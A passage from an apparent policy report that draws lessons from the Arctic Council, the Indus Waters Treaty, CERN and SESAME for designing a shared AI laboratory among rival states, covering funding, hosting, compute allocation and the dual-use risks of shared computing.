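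The Council has survived largely because its members all dislike the alternatives. Russia has about half the Arctic coastline, so climate scientists need its data, and the other members could not expel it anyway, because the Council decides by consensus. A body with a narrower scope, created by an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, has done better. The Belfer Center points out that all ten parties to the agreement, including Russia, have met in person every year since it took effect in 2021.

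Like Russia, the United States has turned science into a political issue. It objected to any direct mention of "climate change" in the joint statement when Denmark took over the chair. A working group can keep measuring permafrost under a different label, but only as long as governments accept that label.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960, after nearly nine years of talks sponsored by the World Bank. David Lilienthal had run the US Tennessee Valley Authority, which Mitrany admired as an example of functional government. Lilienthal had suggested that the two countries develop the river system as a single unit, but the negotiators divided the rivers. India got the three eastern rivers and Pakistan got most of the water in the three western ones, which India may use in limited ways, such as for hydroelectric dams that store little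 water.

Each country appoints a commissioner, normally a senior engineer. The two commissioners are supposed to meet at least once a year, exchange data on river flows and inspect works along the rivers. If they can't agree, a technical "difference" goes to a neutral expert and a legal "dispute" goes to a court of arbitration.

The Indus Waters Treaty survived wars between India and Pakistan in 1965 and 1971 and heavy fighting at Kargil in 1999. India kept paying its share of the cost of new canals in Pakistan during the 1965 war. The payments had been fixed in advance over ten years, and the treaty divided the rivers so that each country could use its own with little help from the other. The two countries kept a technical agreement going by limiting how much they had to do together, which is almost the reverse of Mitrany's idea that states would build peace by working together on technical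 tasks.

Engineers could not keep politics out of the treaty indefinitely. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to consider two Indian dam projects, while India insisted that the questions were technical and belonged with a neutral expert. The two governments were disputing what counted as "technical", and each preferred the label that suited its case. The World Bank paused both requests, then let both go ahead in 2022. India asked to renegotiate the treaty in January 2023.

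On 23 April 2025, the day after the attack at Pahalgam, India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denies such support. The treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it, and it remains in force until both governments ratify another treaty to end it. The court of arbitration ruled in June 2025 that it could still hear the case despite India's announcement. India does not recognise the court and was still refusing to carry out the treaty at the start of 2026.

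India can't yet stop the western rivers because it lacks the reservoirs to hold that much water. Pakistan first lost information, such as notice of when India would flush sediment from its dams. Yet in August 2025 India warned Pakistan of dangerous floods on humanitarian grounds, using its diplomats instead of the treaty's channel.

### Insulating an AI body

The four cases suggest several devices for an AI laboratory or testing centre shared by rivals, and a limit to each of them.

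| Device | Threat | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal body | A deadlock in a larger organisation stops the work | SESAME kept its members during the 2026 war | India suspended a treaty that has no suspension clause |
| Narrow civilian mandate | Members bring in other disputes or suspect military use | Arctic fisheries meetings continued with Russia | CERN did no military work but still cut off Russia |
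| Scientists as delegates | Diplomats use meetings to make political points | Arctic working groups resumed long before ministers | The Indus commissioners could not overrule their governments |
| Neutral host | The host keeps out a rival or favours its own side | Swiss officials eased CERN's shipments to Serpukhov | Iran fired missiles at American bases in Jordan |
| Multi-year funds | A member withholds money to get its way | India paid its instalments during the 1965 war | Iran did not pay its pledge to SESAME |
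| Written procedure | Members refuse to sit in the same room | Arctic projects with Russia resumed in 2023 | Work is slow and lacks direction from above |
| Unofficial expert talks | Governments stop talking | Pugwash scientists discussed arms control across the Cold War divide | The experts could not commit their governments |

A separate treaty would help most where a region already has a deadlocked organisation. A South Asian AI laboratory with its own council and bank account would not have to wait for a SAARC summit. But legal independence can't bind a government willing to ignore the law, so founders should focus on making withdrawal slow and costly. The agreement for ITER, a worldwide project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, barred members from withdrawing during its first ten years. A laboratory could require two years' notice and make a departing member keep paying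 its share during that period.

Scientists are useful as delegates if they can make some decisions without asking their governments each time. CERN's rules let the Council delegate powers to the director-general by a two-thirds majority. An AI laboratory could likewise let its technical committee choose projects within an approved programme, so that a government that wanted to stop one experiment would have to reopen the whole programme. Members would still need the right to object if a project could expose a weakness in their own systems.

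A host country can be acceptable to every member and still be at risk of attack. Jordan has a peace treaty with Israel and is acceptable to SESAME's other members, but it has American air bases. A computing centre would add to the danger, since an attacker might regard it as a military target. The members could keep copies of data in a second country and agree in advance on an alternative meeting place. A host should also promise visas to every member's staff, including during a crisis.

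Funding is easier to protect. The CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026) records that members approved a budget for 2027 and a strategy to 2031, but only took note of the spending plans for those years. A body whose members are rivals would need a firmer commitment, such as payments into a trust fund before construction begins. If running costs were $10 million a year and the fund held $20 million, it could cover eight years of missed payments by a member that normally paid a quarter of those costs, assuming the others kept paying.

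Written procedure takes very little effort to adopt. Members could agree at the founding that a project renewal passes unless a member objects within 30 days, and that video meetings count as formal ones. Norway needed months of quiet diplomacy to arrange something similar after the Arctic Council's work had stopped.

Unofficial talks are the most modest way to keep technical work going, and the hardest to block. Since 1957, the Pugwash Conferences have brought scientists from rival countries together to discuss weapons privately, without speaking for their governments. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed earthquake detectors to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests with few visits by foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then offered to accept three of them. The governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and their 1963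 treaty did not cover underground tests. But the idea had reached the negotiators, and neither government had risked anything by letting its scientists discuss it.

AI scientists from China and the West have held similar meetings since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Indian and Pakistani researchers could use such meetings to draft a common incident form or work out which computing centres to include on a list exchanged between the two countries. Götz Neuneck, a German Pugwash representative writing in the dossier by Albrecht and colleagues, values confidential talks of this kind but warns that scientists "should not be naive", because others can put their results to military use.

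### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for different projects. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, used it in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories". These would be public-private data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, open to companies as well as scientists. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, with €107 million to connect researchers with computing power and data. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed something closer to a single laboratory, costing €30–35 billion over three years, several times CERN's budget for the same period.

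All three proposals are for countries that already share a market and a court. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's concept for regional data centres involves countries with much deeper rivalries and does not yet settle who would get computing time.

SESAME offers a useful precedent for dividing time on a regional computer. Reviewers award most of SESAME's time on scientific merit, but a Turkish consortium is paying for a new beamline and will reserve part of the beamline's time for Turkish users. A regional computer could also combine merit review with reserved national shares. Selection by merit alone would give the most computing time to the country with the strongest universities, which might be the rival its neighbours fear, while strict national shares would waste time on weak projects.

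Suppose ten states share 1,000 H100 chips, divide 40% of the time equally and award the rest on merit. In a 30-day month, each state is sure of

0.04 × 1,000 × 30 = 1,200 chip-days,

which would do about 4 × 10²² operations at the speed used earlier. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a local language, but a state would have to save up its share for about 20 years to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, the same share would reach it in under three months, so members would want to know what everyone was running.

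Deciding who owns the results is harder than allocating machine time. CERN publishes its findings, and nobody loses much because particle measurements have no immediate commercial value. If an AI laboratory published the files of an advanced model, rivals, criminals and companies outside the region could all use it. If it kept the files secret, members would argue over who could have a copy, and a state that left could take a copy with it.

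The ITER agreement (reproduced by Garant, a Russian legal database) sets an intermediate rule that lets the organisation delay publication for a reasonable time to protect inventions. An AI body could similarly delay publication while members repair a flaw or remove dangerous details. It could also keep its most capable models on its own computers and let members query them. That would keep honest users from copying the models, but the staff who ran the computers would be attractive targets for spies, and members would have to trust the host not to take the files during a crisis.

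### Why AI is harder to insulate than particle physics

Data from CERN would be of little help to a weapons designer, but a shared AI computer can do civilian and military work on the same chips. A civilian mandate is therefore less convincing for the computer, unless the other members can check what it is running. The trouble over computers for Serpukhov arose even though physicists wanted them mainly for analysing experiments, and AI chips have much more obvious military uses.

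AI's commercial value creates a different problem for a joint laboratory, because members can often get what they need elsewhere. CERN's members have a good reason to stay after a quarrel, since no single European country could afford its largest accelerator. But a state that leaves a joint AI laboratory can rent chips from a cloud company or download a model. Companies also pay researchers far more than a public laboratory could, and they would probably develop better models while the members were still negotiating where to build the laboratory.

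Both kinds of value increase what a state can gain by breaking the rules. In the game with partial insulation, cheating brings an immediate extra gain of 2, and the threshold is 0.43. If a stolen model or secret use of the computer raised that gain to 4, the threshold would double to about 0.86, well above the 0.67 that applied with no insulation and a gain of 2. A state that also worried about relative gains would need even better detection. Good rules on voting, funding and hosting could keep a laboratory open but would not make members trust what their rivals did there.

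Rivals are therefore more likely to succeed at joint work that they could publish in full, such as tests for false medical advice in regional languages. In South Asia, flood forecasting may be the best candidate. AI models can already predict floods from rainfall and river data, India and Pakistan both lose lives when warnings fail, and India sent flood warnings in 2025 even after it had stopped carrying out the Indus Waters Treaty. A joint forecasting centre would still need upstream data that India now withholds, so the two governments could begin with satellite measurements, which each can get without the other's help.
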